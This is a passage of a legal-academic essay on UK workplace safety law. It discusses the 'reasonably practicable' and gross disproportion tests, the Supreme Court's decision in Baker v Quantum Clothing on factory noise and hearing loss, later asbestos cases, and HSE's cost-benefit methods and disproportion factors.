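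Their argument from logic is that a crime should require a more serious lapse than a duty to pay compensation. They suggest that an employer should owe compensation for refusing a precaution that would have cost less than £1.5 million per death prevented, which was then the Department for Transport's value for preventing one death. The refusal should be a crime, they suggest, only if the precaution would have cost less than about £500,000 per death prevented.

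This goes well beyond the plain reading. A guard rail that costs £1 million for each death it prevents is worth buying on the Department's figure, yet a firm could refuse it without committing an offence. That gives cost three times the weight of safety, and the word "reasonably" supports this weighting no better than it supports "grossly".

The reasoning behind the lower figure is also faulty. Elliott and Appleby derive it from the rule that the prosecution must prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. But the employer bears the burden on this point, as they explain at the start of the article, and only to the civil standard. Their method should therefore give the same threshold in civil and criminal cases. In any case, the standard of proof governs how sure a court must be that an employer did too little, not how much the employer had to do.

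A milder form of their argument has some support in *Baker*. Lord Dyson thought it unreasonable to read the Factories Act as exposing employers to prosecution over dangers they could not reasonably have known about. Lord Mance saw no sign that Parliament meant to separate criminal liability from "the ordinary understanding of reasonable employers". Both were discussing what makes a workplace unsafe, but the same concern applies to the cost of precautions. Many careful people would decline a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth, and it is fair to question why a firm should be criminally liable for doing the same.

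Elliott and Appleby also object to the waste, especially in public services. A hospital that spends £3 million to avert £1 million of harm to its staff has less to spend on patients. They conclude that the criminal threshold for a public body should reflect its budget, in the way that the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence judged whether treatments were worth their cost to the health service. Their conclusion conflicts with *R v Howe* (1999), in which the Court of Appeal held that a company's finances cannot affect the degree of care it owes, because otherwise the employees of a small firm would face more danger than those of a large one. The same reasoning could apply to staff at poor and rich hospitals. But it does not address the complaint about waste, which applies to rich hospitals too.

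### Since 2011

Robert O'Leary, one of Mrs Baker's barristers, noted that employers and insurers had welcomed the Supreme Court's decision as a victory for common sense. In *Factory fit*, he called the decision unsatisfactory in some crucial areas, and not only for claimants.

The Court of Appeal had an early chance to say what *Baker* meant for prosecutions in the joined appeals of Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia later in 2011. According to Elliott and Appleby, it said only that reasonable practicability depends on all the circumstances, mainly the foreseeable risk of injury, how serious the injury would be, and "the implications of suggested methods of avoiding it". This sounds more like Lord Reid's view than Asquith's, but the court was not choosing between them.

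Parliament has not clarified the phrase either. In 2008 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee recommended that the Law Commission review it, out of concern that the phrase's lack of clarity could add to employers' burdens. The government rejected the recommendation. HSE has kept the gross disproportion test in its guidance, and the proposal to drop "grossly" from nuclear regulation would change the test for only one industry.

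A firm that refuses a precaution costing twice the value of its safety benefit may therefore face an inspector who applies a stricter test than the courts have clearly endorsed. The firm has a respectable argument, based on *Marshall* and Lord Mance's reasoning, that the refusal was lawful. But to use that argument, it may have to risk prosecution and persuade a jury that spending the money would have been unreasonable.

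## Baker v Quantum Clothing and what an employer should have known

An employer can weigh a risk against what it would take to avert it only if it knows about the risk. In *Edwards* and *Marshall*, nobody could have found the flaw in the rock before it fell. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* was harder because by the early 1970s scientists had measured the harm done by the noise of knitting machines, but official guidance treated that harm as acceptable until the late 1980s. The Supreme Court held by three to two that a factory could count as "safe" under section 29 of the Factories Act 1961 if it met the standards of its day, even though it had damaged a worker's hearing.

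### The noise and the harm

Stephanie Baker started work at a factory in Sutton in Ashfield, Nottinghamshire, in 1971, when she was 15. For the next 18 years, the noise around her averaged 85 to 86 decibels over an eight-hour day. The trial judge, Judge Inglis, found that the noise had slightly damaged her hearing and played a small part in her tinnitus. He would have awarded her £5,000 if her employer had been liable.

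He heard her claim with six others as test cases for the knitting industry of Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire. A great deal of money depended on them. Thompsons Solicitors' *Textile "low level" deafness test cases* reports more than 4,000 deafness claims from the textile industry. All seven claimants lost in 2007. The other six could not show that noise in the relevant job had damaged their hearing at all.

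Small differences in decibels matter because the scale is logarithmic. Every extra 3 decibels doubles the sound energy, although a listener may hardly notice the change. A worker at 90 decibels receives about two and a half times as much sound energy as one at 86.

The key noise limit in *Baker* was 90 dB(A), which came from a Code of Practice that the Department of Employment published in 1972, drawing on research by Professor Burns and Dr Robinson. If steady noise over an eight-hour day exceeded that level, the employer was supposed to reduce it or provide ear protectors. The Code warned that people vary widely in susceptibility, so the limits were "not in themselves guaranteed to remove all risk". It described them as maximum acceptable levels, not desirable ones.

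By 1976 an employer could also have estimated how many workers it was harming. The Supreme Court considered tables from a British Standard published that July, which give the extra share of 60-year-olds who would reach a set level of hearing loss because of noise at work. The extra share was about 6 in 100 after 40 years at 86 decibels, and about 4 in 100 after 20 years. At 84 decibels the figures were 4 and 2. The tables tended to exaggerate the effect of noise below 90 decibels.

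The typical injury was modest. According to one comparison before the judge, the tenth of people with the worst hearing had a loss of 35 decibels after 30 years of exposure to noise at 85 decibels, against 31.5 decibels for people of the same age who had not worked in noise. Judge Inglis concluded that the risk was minimal below 85 decibels and accelerated above that level. He said long exposure in the high 80s would cause significant hearing loss in "at least a substantial minority" of people.

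### The liability dates

The courts had to decide when an employer became liable for leaving workers unprotected from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. They asked when the employer should have realised it had to act, then added time to put protection in place. They also distinguished average employers from Meridian (part of the Courtaulds group) and Pretty Polly, which both knew more than most.

| Decision | Average employers | Better-informed employers | Time allowed for protection |
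| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial judge, 2007 | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 | Two years |
| Court of Appeal, 2009, in negligence | January 1988 | Late 1983 | Six to nine months |
| Court of Appeal, 2009, under the Factories Act | January 1978 | January 1978 | Six to nine months |
| Supreme Court majority, 2011 | 1 January 1990 | Start of 1985 | Two years |

The trial judge and the Supreme Court majority used the same dates for negligence and for the Act. They treated Quantum, which had inherited the liabilities of Mrs Baker's employer, as an average employer. The Court of Appeal put Quantum with the better-informed firms when it considered negligence.

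Judge Inglis thought an average employer could rely on the Code until a 1987 consultation paper made the terms of a new European directive generally known. He allowed two more years, which took the date to 1 January 1990, when the Noise at Work Regulations 1989 came into force. So for noise between 85 and 90 decibels, the general law never required an average employer to act before the regulations did.

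Lady Justice Smith, in the Court of Appeal, objected that the two years included time for measuring noise and settling a policy, which firms should already have done. Lord Mance replied that the Code called for a survey only where noise might exceed 90 decibels. He also noted that there was little evidence about how long it should take to provide protection. The available evidence gives the judge's figure some support, since getting people to wear earmuffs all day takes longer than buying them. Courtaulds set up a noise committee at the end of 1982, but aimed for only 80% of the workers concerned to accept hearing protection by the end of 1985.

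### Larner v British Steel and absolute safety

Under section 29, the worker first had to prove that the workplace was not safe, and the employer needed its defence of reasonable practicability only if the worker succeeded. The dispute in *Baker* was mainly about whether the employer's knowledge was relevant at the first stage or the second.

In *Larner v British Steel* (1993), a structure with an undetected crack had fallen on a worker. The Court of Appeal held that "safe" was an ordinary English word and that whether a place was safe was a question of fact, regardless of what the employer could have foreseen. The judges did not think this unfair, because the employer could still argue in its defence that it had done everything reasonably practicable. British Steel had not raised that defence. Scottish judges reached the same view in *Mains v Uniroyal Englebert Tyres*, in which a machine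 moved unexpectedly, for reasons nobody ever discovered, and trapped a man's hand.

Smith agreed with *Larner* and followed it. She held that what is objectively unsafe "cannot change with time". If 85 decibels deafened one worker, the factory was unsafe for that worker, even if the person at the next machine came to no harm. She considered what employers could have known only when she reached the defence. She thought an average-sized knitting firm could have used the British Standard to assess the risk by early 1977, and should have provided ear protectors by January 1978. Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* gives the resulting award as £3,334, which Mrs Baker later lost.

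### Lord Mance on relative safety

Lord Mance held that a court must judge safety objectively, but "by reference to the knowledge and standards of the time". He argued that Smith's unchanging standard was really the standard of the year the case came to trial, so a court hearing the same claim twenty years later might apply a different one. He also denied that one injury proves a workplace unsafe, since every human activity carries some risk. He quoted Lord Hobhouse's remark in an earlier case that asking whether a machine is safe is not like asking whether a bird is a sparrow or a sparrowhawk.

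He reasoned that if safety is relative, it must depend partly on foreseeability. He found support in cases on the old duty to fence dangerous machinery. Since *Hindle v Birtwhistle* (1897), in which a shuttle flew out of a loom and injured a weaver, courts had treated machinery as dangerous only if people could reasonably anticipate injury from it. He thought the same test should apply to "safe", since it is the opposite of "dangerous".

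The dissenting judges answered this well by pointing out that the fencing duty contained no defence of reasonable practicability, so an employer could rely on its lack of foresight only through the meaning of "dangerous". Section 29 did contain that defence, so there was no need to read foresight into the word "safe" as well.

Smith and both dissenting justices agreed with the majority that an employer cannot reasonably be expected to act on a risk it could not have known about, but they disagreed about who has to prove whether the risk was foreseeable. Under *Larner*, an employer whose building collapsed because of a hidden crack had to show that it could not have foreseen the danger. After *Baker*, which overruled *Larner* on this point, the worker has to show that the place was foreseeably unsafe by the standards of the day. O'Leary expected many claimants to need witnesses or experts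 to establish those standards, which can be difficult decades later. One witness thought that Quantum's predecessor had produced a safety policy in about 1977, but that it had probably been destroyed when the company folded.

The relative reading did help claimants, because a duty that depends on current knowledge can extend to dangers that people come to recognise later. Parliament did not have noise in mind when it passed section 29, and Lord Mance doubted that an absolute duty of safety could cover gradual hearing loss. The other justices were willing to apply the section to noise in any case.

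### Relying on official guidance

The employers won because Judge Inglis found that a reasonable employer could accept a small known risk for as long as official guidance accepted it. Lord Mance and Lord Dyson saw no reason to disturb that finding. The employers' success did not depend on the risk being unforeseeable. The Code itself warned about noise below 90 decibels, and Judge Inglis thought it would be "futile to hide behind" the Code on that point.

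There was plenty of evidence that 90 decibels was the accepted limit. Independent engineers testified that consultants had advised their clients to work to it until the late 1980s. A factory inspector who measured 89 decibels at Pretty Polly in 1975 recommended no action. That same year, a government advisory committee kept the limit at 90 because it thought limited resources should go first to the workers at greatest risk. At the start of the 1980s, many people in industry still worked in noise above 90 decibels.

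Lord Mance also thought the statistics could equally support a lower limit. If an extra 6 people in 100 at 86 decibels obliged an employer to act, it was hard to see why an extra 4 in 100 at 84 did not. Mrs Baker's side had argued at trial that 80 was the only acceptable limit, yet employers had no general duty to supply ear protectors on request at 80 decibels until the 2005 regulations. He concluded that a court could not use the tables to set the limit and had to look at what responsible employers thought at the time.

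This argument is only half convincing. The tables do not show where to draw the line, but weighing risk against sacrifice could have done so. If ear protectors were cheap, it might have been reasonable to offer them at 84 decibels too. Difficulty in choosing between 84 and 85 does not justify choosing 90. Lord Mance's better point was that Mrs Baker worked at 86 decibels, and the judge's finding about a "substantial minority" concerned the high 80s.

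Lord Dyson said that no rule of law makes a code the measure of reasonable care. He gave examples of codes that would not protect an employer: one whose standards had dropped because of heavy lobbying, one in a field where workers, unions, employers and legislators had all become fatalistic, and one that had fallen behind the science. He found none of these faults in the 1972 Code, which an expert committee had prepared with care. He added that an employer who knows, or ought to know, that guidance is out of date can no longer rely on it.

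"Rely" is a slightly odd word here, because an employer could benefit from the Code without reading it. Another defendant, a small clothing firm called Guy Warwick, produced no evidence that anyone there had heard of the Code, but the courts still judged the firm by the Code's limit. That makes more sense if the Code is evidence of how much protection a reasonable employer would have given than if the point is to protect firms that took official advice in good faith.

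### The dissents

Lord Kerr thought the Code should have worried employers. It warned that some workers could lose hearing below 90 decibels, without estimating how many or how badly. Lord Dyson had taken the Code to mean that the risk was officially very small, but Lord Kerr pointed out that nothing in it said so. The Secretary of State had called the Code "a blueprint for action" in his foreword, and Lord Kerr remarked that it was "certainly not a blueprint for inaction".

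From 1976 the British Standard let an employer estimate roughly what share of its workforce would suffer hearing loss. An employer who did so would have found that a significant minority was at risk, and Judge Inglis found that cost was no reason to withhold ear protectors. On this view the employers were negligent from the late 1970s and also had no defence under the Act.

Lord Kerr was particularly critical of the expert evidence. One engineer, Mr Bramer, agreed that his advice had addressed how to comply with the law and the Code, not how to avoid foreseeable risk to the workforce. Lord Kerr found it "remarkable" that an employer could escape liability because it had not asked the right question and its expert had not directed it to the right issue. He also objected to disregarding workers who were unusually vulnerable to hearing loss. In his view, an employer's duty extends to them, and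 the law should not deny people protection "simply because they are a minority".

Lord Clarke observed that the science had hardly changed since 1970, but that industry and regulators had changed their view of how much risk they could disregard. He preferred *Larner*, partly because employers are better placed than workers to insure against unforeseeable risks and to investigate dangers, and because a strict duty gives them a reason to do so. But he would have found the employers liable even on the majority's definition of "safe".

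Lord Saville, in a judgment of two sentences, said the contrary views depended "to a significant degree on hindsight". This is a fair criticism of Lord Kerr's definition of safety, under which a workplace could be called unsafe because of what people learned later. It is less fair to his view of the facts, which rests on documents that employers could have read by 1976. Even so, assuming that those documents would have stood out may involve some hindsight. The engineers had never known an employer to use the statistical tables to predict harm to its own workers, and Lord Kerr quoted Mr Justice Mustill's warning that papers collected for a trial "once formed part of a flood of print".

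### Why greater knowledge brought earlier liability

The rule about better-informed employers comes from negligence law. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but must keep reasonably up to date with developing knowledge. An employer that knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions.

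In the first half of 1983, Courtaulds' legal department and medical officer strongly recommended hearing protectors for everyone exposed to between 85 and 90 decibels. Since 1982 the group had also opposed a European proposal for an 85-decibel limit on economic and competition grounds, without arguing that noise at that level was harmless. Judge Inglis held that a large company that had fought the proposal in this way could not claim ignorance of the facts after the beginning of 1983.

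A December 1982 memorandum at Pretty Polly advised that nobody should work an eight-hour day above 80 decibels if the company wanted no risk of hearing damage. An attached table put the risk of damage after 40 years at 10% for workers at 85 decibels and 21% for those at 90.

Quantum's position was fairly similar to that of the other two companies. Its group risk manager knew about the European proposal, and in 1983 an insurer advised ear protection above 87 decibels in one of Quantum's factories. The Court of Appeal thought it irrational to treat Quantum more leniently than the other two. The Supreme Court majority restored the judge's finding that Quantum's managers had no better understanding than most employers, who took 90 decibels as the official limit.

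Lord Mance would have held that all the firms should have recognised the need to act by the same date. In his view, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had read public documents and formed a stricter opinion than other employers about what to do, without discovering anything new. He thought that holding them liable meant blaming them "for ploughing a lone furrow but not doing so deeply enough". He accepted that extra liability is appropriate when a firm's research produces new knowledge.

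Lord Dyson disagreed, so Lord Mance's view had no majority and the judge's date of 1985 stood. Lord Dyson seems right. The Code helped average employers because they could reasonably believe that the risk below 90 decibels was acceptable, but Courtaulds and Pretty Polly no longer believed this. The finding cost neither company anything in these test cases, since none of the claimants against them had proved hearing loss from the noise, but it mattered for the other claims awaiting the outcome.

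### Ignorance and hindsight

O'Leary concluded that employers "might be well advised to keep their heads buried in the sand". Judge Inglis had acknowledged that it was "not attractive" for firms with safety departments to be worse off than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this inevitable if liability depends on what each employer understood.

The incentive not to investigate is real, though weaker than O'Leary suggests. Courtaulds became liable only for failing to protect its workers within two years of understanding the danger, so the ruling does not penalise a firm that investigates and then hands out earmuffs. The incentive affects firms that suspect they will not want to pay for the protection an investigation shows is needed. These firms are also judged by what they *ought* to have known, so they cannot ignore well-publicised science forever. In *Thompson v Smiths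 Shiprepairers* (1984), a claim about much louder noise in shipyards, Mustill held that employers had no excuse for ignorance after the government published a booklet on the subject in 1963.

It is harder for a court to deal with an entire industry that declines to investigate a risk. Mustill said that an employer does not escape liability merely by proving that others were just as negligent, but also that a court must be slow to blame it for not doing more than the rest of its industry. If no firm investigates, there may be no newer knowledge to hold against any of them, and the common practice does not change.

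Opposition to new rules raises a similar problem. The European Commission withdrew its 1982 proposal in 1984 after industry greeted it with dismay. A less stringent directive followed in 1986, and average employers became liable by reference to that directive. Nobody found that lobbying had caused the delay. If it did, the industry postponed its liability to injured workers as well as the regulation. Lord Dyson's exception for lobbying concerns a code whose standards have been lowered. It might not cover a code that stays lax because employers have resisted a stricter one.

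The case for protecting employers from hindsight is much weaker when people at the time could have recognised the danger, as they could in *Baker*. The decision protected employers mainly from a later change in what people would tolerate, and the workers who lost some of their hearing bore the consequences.

### Reception and later cases

Defendants and insurers liked the result. Woods (2011) wrote in *Case Comment* that it closed the floodgates the Court of Appeal had opened and effectively eliminated claims about noise of 85 to 90 decibels between 1978 and 1990. That is a slight overstatement, because better-informed employers remained liable from 1985. Jonathan Clarke, a barrister from the same chambers as Mrs Baker's leading counsel, told Solicitors Journal that judging Mrs Baker's safety by the beliefs of the time was "absurd", since "safe means safe". O'Leary pointed out that five of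 the nine judges who heard the case would have found for her.

The exception for better-informed employers is of little use to a worker who cannot prove what the employer knew. In *Briggs v RHM*, another claim about noise below 90 decibels before 1990, the claimant cited Judge Inglis's ruling on greater than average knowledge. The judge in *Briggs* had no evidence that the defendants had such knowledge, or when they acquired it, so could not find a breach of duty.

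Asbestos claims have raised the same questions about official guidance. Mr Bussey, a plumber, cut asbestos cement pipes between 1965 and 1968. Crown Office Chambers' *Bussey v Anglia Heating Limited* (2018) explains that the trial judge thought the claim had to fail because Mr Bussey's exposure was below the levels in guidance that the Factory Inspectorate issued in 1970. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal provides guidance on forseeability in mesothelioma claims* reports that the court called for a "more nuanced approach" and held that the guidance was not a universal test of what an employer should have foreseen. The guidance was also issued after Mr Bussey's exposure, so it would have been strange to judge his employer by it. The court's approach is consistent with Lord Dyson's view that a code is evidence and not a rule.

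The Court of Appeal's *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* (2024) is a clearer example of a court refusing to judge an employer with hindsight. Thomas White was a junior hospital laboratory technician from about 1949 to 1960, when the laboratory used asbestos mats under its Bunsen burners. He breathed in small amounts of dust for perhaps 12 minutes a day, and died of mesothelioma in 2020. The trial judge accepted that the dust had materially increased his risk of the disease. But researchers did not establish the link between asbestos and mesothelioma until 1965, and an expert in the 1950s would probably have told the hospital not to worry. The claim failed both at trial and on appeal.

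Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, who gave the judgment, thought the relevant question was whether an employer who had sought proper advice would have been told to take precautions. This partly meets Lord Kerr's complaint about employers who never ask, because a court can hold them to the advice they would have received. The approach has limits, since Mr Bramer would probably have recommended 90 decibels, mentioned that a few people might still lose some hearing, and referred questions about the size of the risk to a doctor.

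CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies legal test of reasonable foreseeability in mesothelioma claims* concludes that foreseeability depends on how much of a substance a worker was exposed to, as well as what the substance was. Courts still use the older negligence cases. In *David Abbott & Ors v Ministry of Defence* (2026), which concerned hearing loss among former members of the armed forces, the High Court quoted Mustill's distinction between reasonably following "the same line of inaction as other employers" and failing to be sufficiently alert.

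*Baker* also affected prosecutions under the 1974 Act. In *Tangerine*, the Court of Appeal accepted that foreseeability helps determine whether there is a risk that an employer must address. But the court did not let employers wait for a danger to become obvious. Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes Lord Justice Hughes as saying that the general duties require employers "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

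## Whether the weighing needs numbers

Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner must make a "computation", which suggests arithmetic, but the Coal Board in *Edwards* had not offered adequate figures for one. The judges in *Baker* had more data, because employers could use the British Standard to estimate how many workers would lose hearing at each noise level. But the judges did not put a price on the lost hearing or compare it with the price of ear protectors.

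Risk analysts in high-hazard industries sometimes do this weighing with numbers. Those who favour it argue that without figures, the assumptions behind a judgement are hard to see and similar cases can be decided differently. Opponents argue that "reasonably practicable" calls for a judgement on all the circumstances, which a ratio can distort. Lord Keith's doubts in *Marshall* about relying on proportion alone support this view, as does Lord Reid's concern about a false sense of security, which is hard to value in money.

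### The value and cost of preventing a death

HSE likens weighing risk against sacrifice to comparing apples and pears, because the two are measured in different units. Cost-benefit analysis converts both into money using the value of preventing a fatality, which is the amount society considers worth spending, on average, to avoid one death. The figure rests largely on what people would pay for small reductions in risk, and is not a sum anyone is expected to accept in exchange for their own life. If each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

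The current official estimate of the cost of a fatal injury at work, in HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, meaning the loss of life itself, and the rest is financial, including lost output, health care and legal costs. HSE publishes the figure mainly for judging proposed regulations and other interventions, and recommends testing how much a result changes with a different value.

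Employers bear only £111,200 of that £2,264,000, and most of the cost falls on the people killed and their families. A firm that counted only its own losses would therefore count about 5% of the benefit of preventing a death, which is a good reason to make it use the full cost to society.

Duty-holders may first find an older figure in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which deals specifically with ALARP decisions. It still gives a 2003 value of £1,336,800 for preventing a death, doubled for deaths from cancer. A firm that compared this figure with today's equipment prices would undervalue preventing a death by about two-fifths.

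The other half of the comparison is the cost of preventing a fatality, which Elliott and Appleby explain is the cost of a precaution divided by the number of deaths it would avoid. A £3 million barrier that would save two lives therefore costs £1.5 million per death prevented. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the barrier is justified if that figure is less than the value of preventing a fatality. Under HSE's approach to ALARP, the analyst first multiplies that value by a *disproportion factor*, the number of times the cost may exceed the benefit before the firm can refuse the precaution.

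### Where the disproportion factors come from

HSE gives a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Its nuclear safety division took these as a starting point, and its division for other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb.

HSE traces these numbers, which no court chose, to its own submission to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, and HSE (1988) responded with a document on nuclear power stations. The framework that developed from it has three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable, risks in the middle band are tolerable if they are ALARP, and regulators do not press for further reductions in the bottom band.

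According to the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the nuclear industry uses a disproportion factor of 10 for the highest risks in the middle band and 1 for the lowest. A factor of 1 gives cost and benefit equal weight, yet HSE maintains that "the disproportion must always be gross". For those lowest risks, nuclear practice is closer to the plain reading of the statute than to HSE's own principle.

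HSE has no formula for choosing a factor and expects the duty-holder to justify its choice in the circumstances. In its checklist, HSE allows for factors from 1 upwards and considers a factor above 10 unlikely, even for an explosion that would kill 20 people.

### One precaution at three levels of risk

Suppose a plant will run for another 20 years, and each year has a 1-in-100 chance of an accident that would kill ten people. The expected number of deaths over that period is two. If preventing each death is valued at an illustrative £2 million, a precaution that removed the whole risk would be worth £4 million, but it costs £6 million.

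Whether the firm must buy the precaution depends on the factor applied. On a plain balance, it may refuse because the cost exceeds the benefit. With a factor of 3, it must spend up to £12 million, so it has to buy the precaution. With a factor of 10, it would have to spend up to £40 million.

Now suppose that the engineers' estimate of the yearly chance is wrong by a factor of ten in one direction or the other.

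| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected deaths over 20 years | Value of the precaution | Plain balance | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | £0.4 million | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | £4 million | May refuse | Must buy | Must buy |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | £40 million | Must buy | Must buy | Must buy |

If the chance is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, all three tests give the same answer, so it makes no difference whether the disproportion has to be "gross". Errors of this size are realistic for rare accidents. A plant with a 1-in-100 yearly risk of an accident has about an 82% chance of going 20 years without one, and a plant with a 1-in-1,000 risk has about a 98% chance. The engineers could therefore learn very little from 20 accident-free years about which kind of plant they had.

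The calculation can still help if the engineers use it to find how likely the accident would have to be before the firm had to pay for the precaution. That threshold is about 1 in 67 a year on a plain balance, 1 in 200 with a factor of 3, and 1 in 670 with a factor of 10. Experts who cannot agree whether the chance is 1 in 80 or 1 in 150 may still agree that it is higher than 1 in 200.

HSE usually expects a firm to repeat its calculation with different assumptions before rejecting a precaution. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the firm has used the most cautious value, HSE is not persuaded by a cost that exceeds the limit by less than that factor. For instance, if the chance is 1 in 1,000, the limit with a factor of 10 is £4 million, and the £6 million precaution is only 1.5 times that. HSE would want better evidence before accepting the refusal that the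 table allows.

HSE's examples show how easy it is to overlook probability. HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate, but it does not say how likely the explosion is. The example in its checklist is a smaller explosion, which would kill 20 people and injure 340, at a plant with a 25-year life. This explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, so eliminating the risk is worth only £9,283. Even if that figure is multiplied by 10, the firm would have to spend no more than about £93,000. If the same explosion killed 150 people, with injuries in proportion, the limit would be about £700,000 at the checklist's 2003 values. So £1 million is not obviously proportionate if the larger explosion is equally rare.

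### Elliott and Appleby's two thresholds

Elliott and Appleby would account for this uncertainty in their separate legal thresholds for compensation and crime. They treat the cost of preventing a fatality as a curve that shows how likely each possible figure is. An employer who refused a precaution would owe compensation if the middle of the curve fell below the value of preventing a fatality, but would commit a crime only if nearly all of the curve fell below it. To allow for this, they set the criminal threshold at £500,000, a third of the £1.5 million threshold for compensation. Using HSE's current value of preventing a fatality, the thresholds would be about £750,000 and £2.3 million.

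The argument is mistaken about the burden of proof, and it also gives firms the most freedom where they know least. The factor of three is only an example. The proper gap between the two thresholds would depend on the width of the curve. For a familiar machine guard, the curve may be narrow and the thresholds close together.

The curve for the example plant could be very wide. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk for £600,000. On the middle estimate it would be worth £4 million, and refusing it would be indefensible. But if the chance of an accident might be as low as 1 in 1,000, the precaution might cost £3 million per death prevented, which is more than the £2 million value of preventing a death. A court that could not rule out the lower estimate would have to acquit. A firm could then protect itself from prosecution by not investigating the risk. HSE's approach is better because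 HSE expects a firm that is unsure of the risk to make cautious assumptions.

### What figures can expose

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that nuclear operators often calculate how much a measure would reduce risk but seldom analyse the cost in the same way. Most of their ALARP arguments are qualitative, and the Taskforce thinks this can lead operators and regulators to make disproportionate decisions.

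One of its examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. While regulators were assessing the design, its developers added expensive filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. The Taskforce says the filters cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit and calls the safety gain negligible.

A rough calculation supports that description. If the Taskforce means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters reduced a person's dose by at most 0.0001 millisieverts a year. Regulators assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by about 0.005% per millisievert. On that assumption, each year's filtering would reduce a person's risk of fatal cancer by at most 5 in a billion. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, doubled for cancer, that reduction is worth about 2 pence per person. If 100,000 people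 received the full benefit, it would be worth about £2,300 a year, or £23,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. Anyone who still wanted the filters would need to dispute at least one of these figures.

The Taskforce wanted nuclear projects to be faster and cheaper, and its evidence is a handful of cases, so its report does not show how often qualitative judgements go wrong. Figures also do not always favour spending less. In *Managing risks to the public*, the UK government expects wider use of standard values to increase safety measures in some areas and curb them in others.

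Although the Taskforce wants more calculation, its proposed legal test does not require any. The test lists six considerations, including the likelihood of the hazard, the number of people it might harm, the cost, and whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, but gives none of them a weight. The government's plan is somewhat different. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers, and planned to consult by the summer of 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised work on defining risk was more than 90 days late.

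### Putting uncertainty into the calculation

Good analysis can at least make uncertainty visible. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) consider whether a firm should use a neural network to look for defects in X-ray images of welds. They compare three methods: a human inspector, assumed to be perfect, checks every image at £350 per image; the network works alone; or the network works first and sends the more serious defects it reports to the inspector.

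Di Francesco and colleagues tested the network on 246 images. These included 60 welds with a lack of penetration, the defect with the costliest failures in their analysis, and the network identified all 60. They still put the chance that it will pass the next such weld as sound at about 1 in 64, because they started by treating the network's four possible answers as equally likely and then updated on the test results.

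On their illustrative figures, a failure from this defect costs nearly £100,000 on average. The risk of an error that nobody has seen the network make therefore adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each weld with the defect, which is more than four times the inspector's fee.

The best method also depended on how common defects were. If cracking were the only defect, the combined method would be best only when more than 87.2% of welds were sound. A firm that misjudged the quality of its welding could therefore choose the wrong method even if it knew exactly how accurate its network was.

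Their method picks the option with the lowest expected total cost. It weighs cost and risk evenly, with no disproportion factor, even though three of the five authors list HSE as an affiliation. A firm could use the method to organise its evidence, but on HSE's reading of the law, the result alone would not justify refusing a precaution.

### What HSE lets a calculation decide

Di Francesco and colleagues quote a warning from the Turner Review, the Financial Services Authority's 2009 report on the financial crisis, that "mathematical sophistication ended up not containing risk, but providing false assurance". Safety calculations can also give false assurance if their inputs are poor. Maguire (2008) criticised the "almost blind" use in safety arguments of a value that the Department for Transport had set for road deaths. Analysts often multiplied or divided it by powers of ten to get values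 for other classes of accident.

The number of expected deaths also doesn't reflect whether people die in one accident or several. One accident that kills ten people counts the same as ten accidents that each kill one. HSE thinks society is more averse to the single large accident and that the judgement of gross disproportion should reflect this, but it acknowledges that the courts have given no guidance on such concerns. An analyst can allow for the aversion by choosing a higher factor, but the calculation doesn't determine how much higher it should be.

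HSE lets cost-benefit analysis inform a decision about further precautions, but a firm cannot rely on it alone to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A firm cannot use the analysis to avoid a specific statutory duty, or to justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering. It also cannot use the analysis to reject relevant good practice, unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective.

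HSE also restricts what a firm may count as a cost. It excludes the extra price of deluxe equipment and any costs that fall on other people. If an oil platform stops production while workers fit a safety device, the oil left in the ground is not lost, so the firm can count little more than the cost of the delay. The firm must also count every safety benefit, including avoided injuries and, where appropriate, avoided evacuation costs.

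If a precaution saves £1 million in repairs, HSE normally deducts that from the precaution's cost. If the saving were counted as a safety benefit instead, a factor of 3 would require the firm to spend up to £3 million more. HSE accepts that a saving may be counted this way when the plant that would need repair itself serves a safety purpose, such as treating hazardous waste.

### Why a firm's means do not count

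A £6 million precaution would bankrupt some firms and make little difference to others, but the calculation treats the cost as £6 million for both. This is consistent with *R v Howe*, in which, Elliott and Appleby report, the Court of Appeal refused to let a small firm's employees face more danger because the firm had less money. *Howe* was an appeal about sentencing, so the court was not deciding whether any precaution was reasonably practicable. But regulators apply the same principle. HSE describes it as keeping a level playing field, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds all duty-holders to one standard "regardless of the size, resources or influence" of each.

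A legal duty that depended on a firm's means would be hard to defend, because a firm could lower it by paying out its profits or by putting its most dangerous work into a company with few assets. Firms that paid for safety would also have to compete with firms that could say they were too poor to do so.

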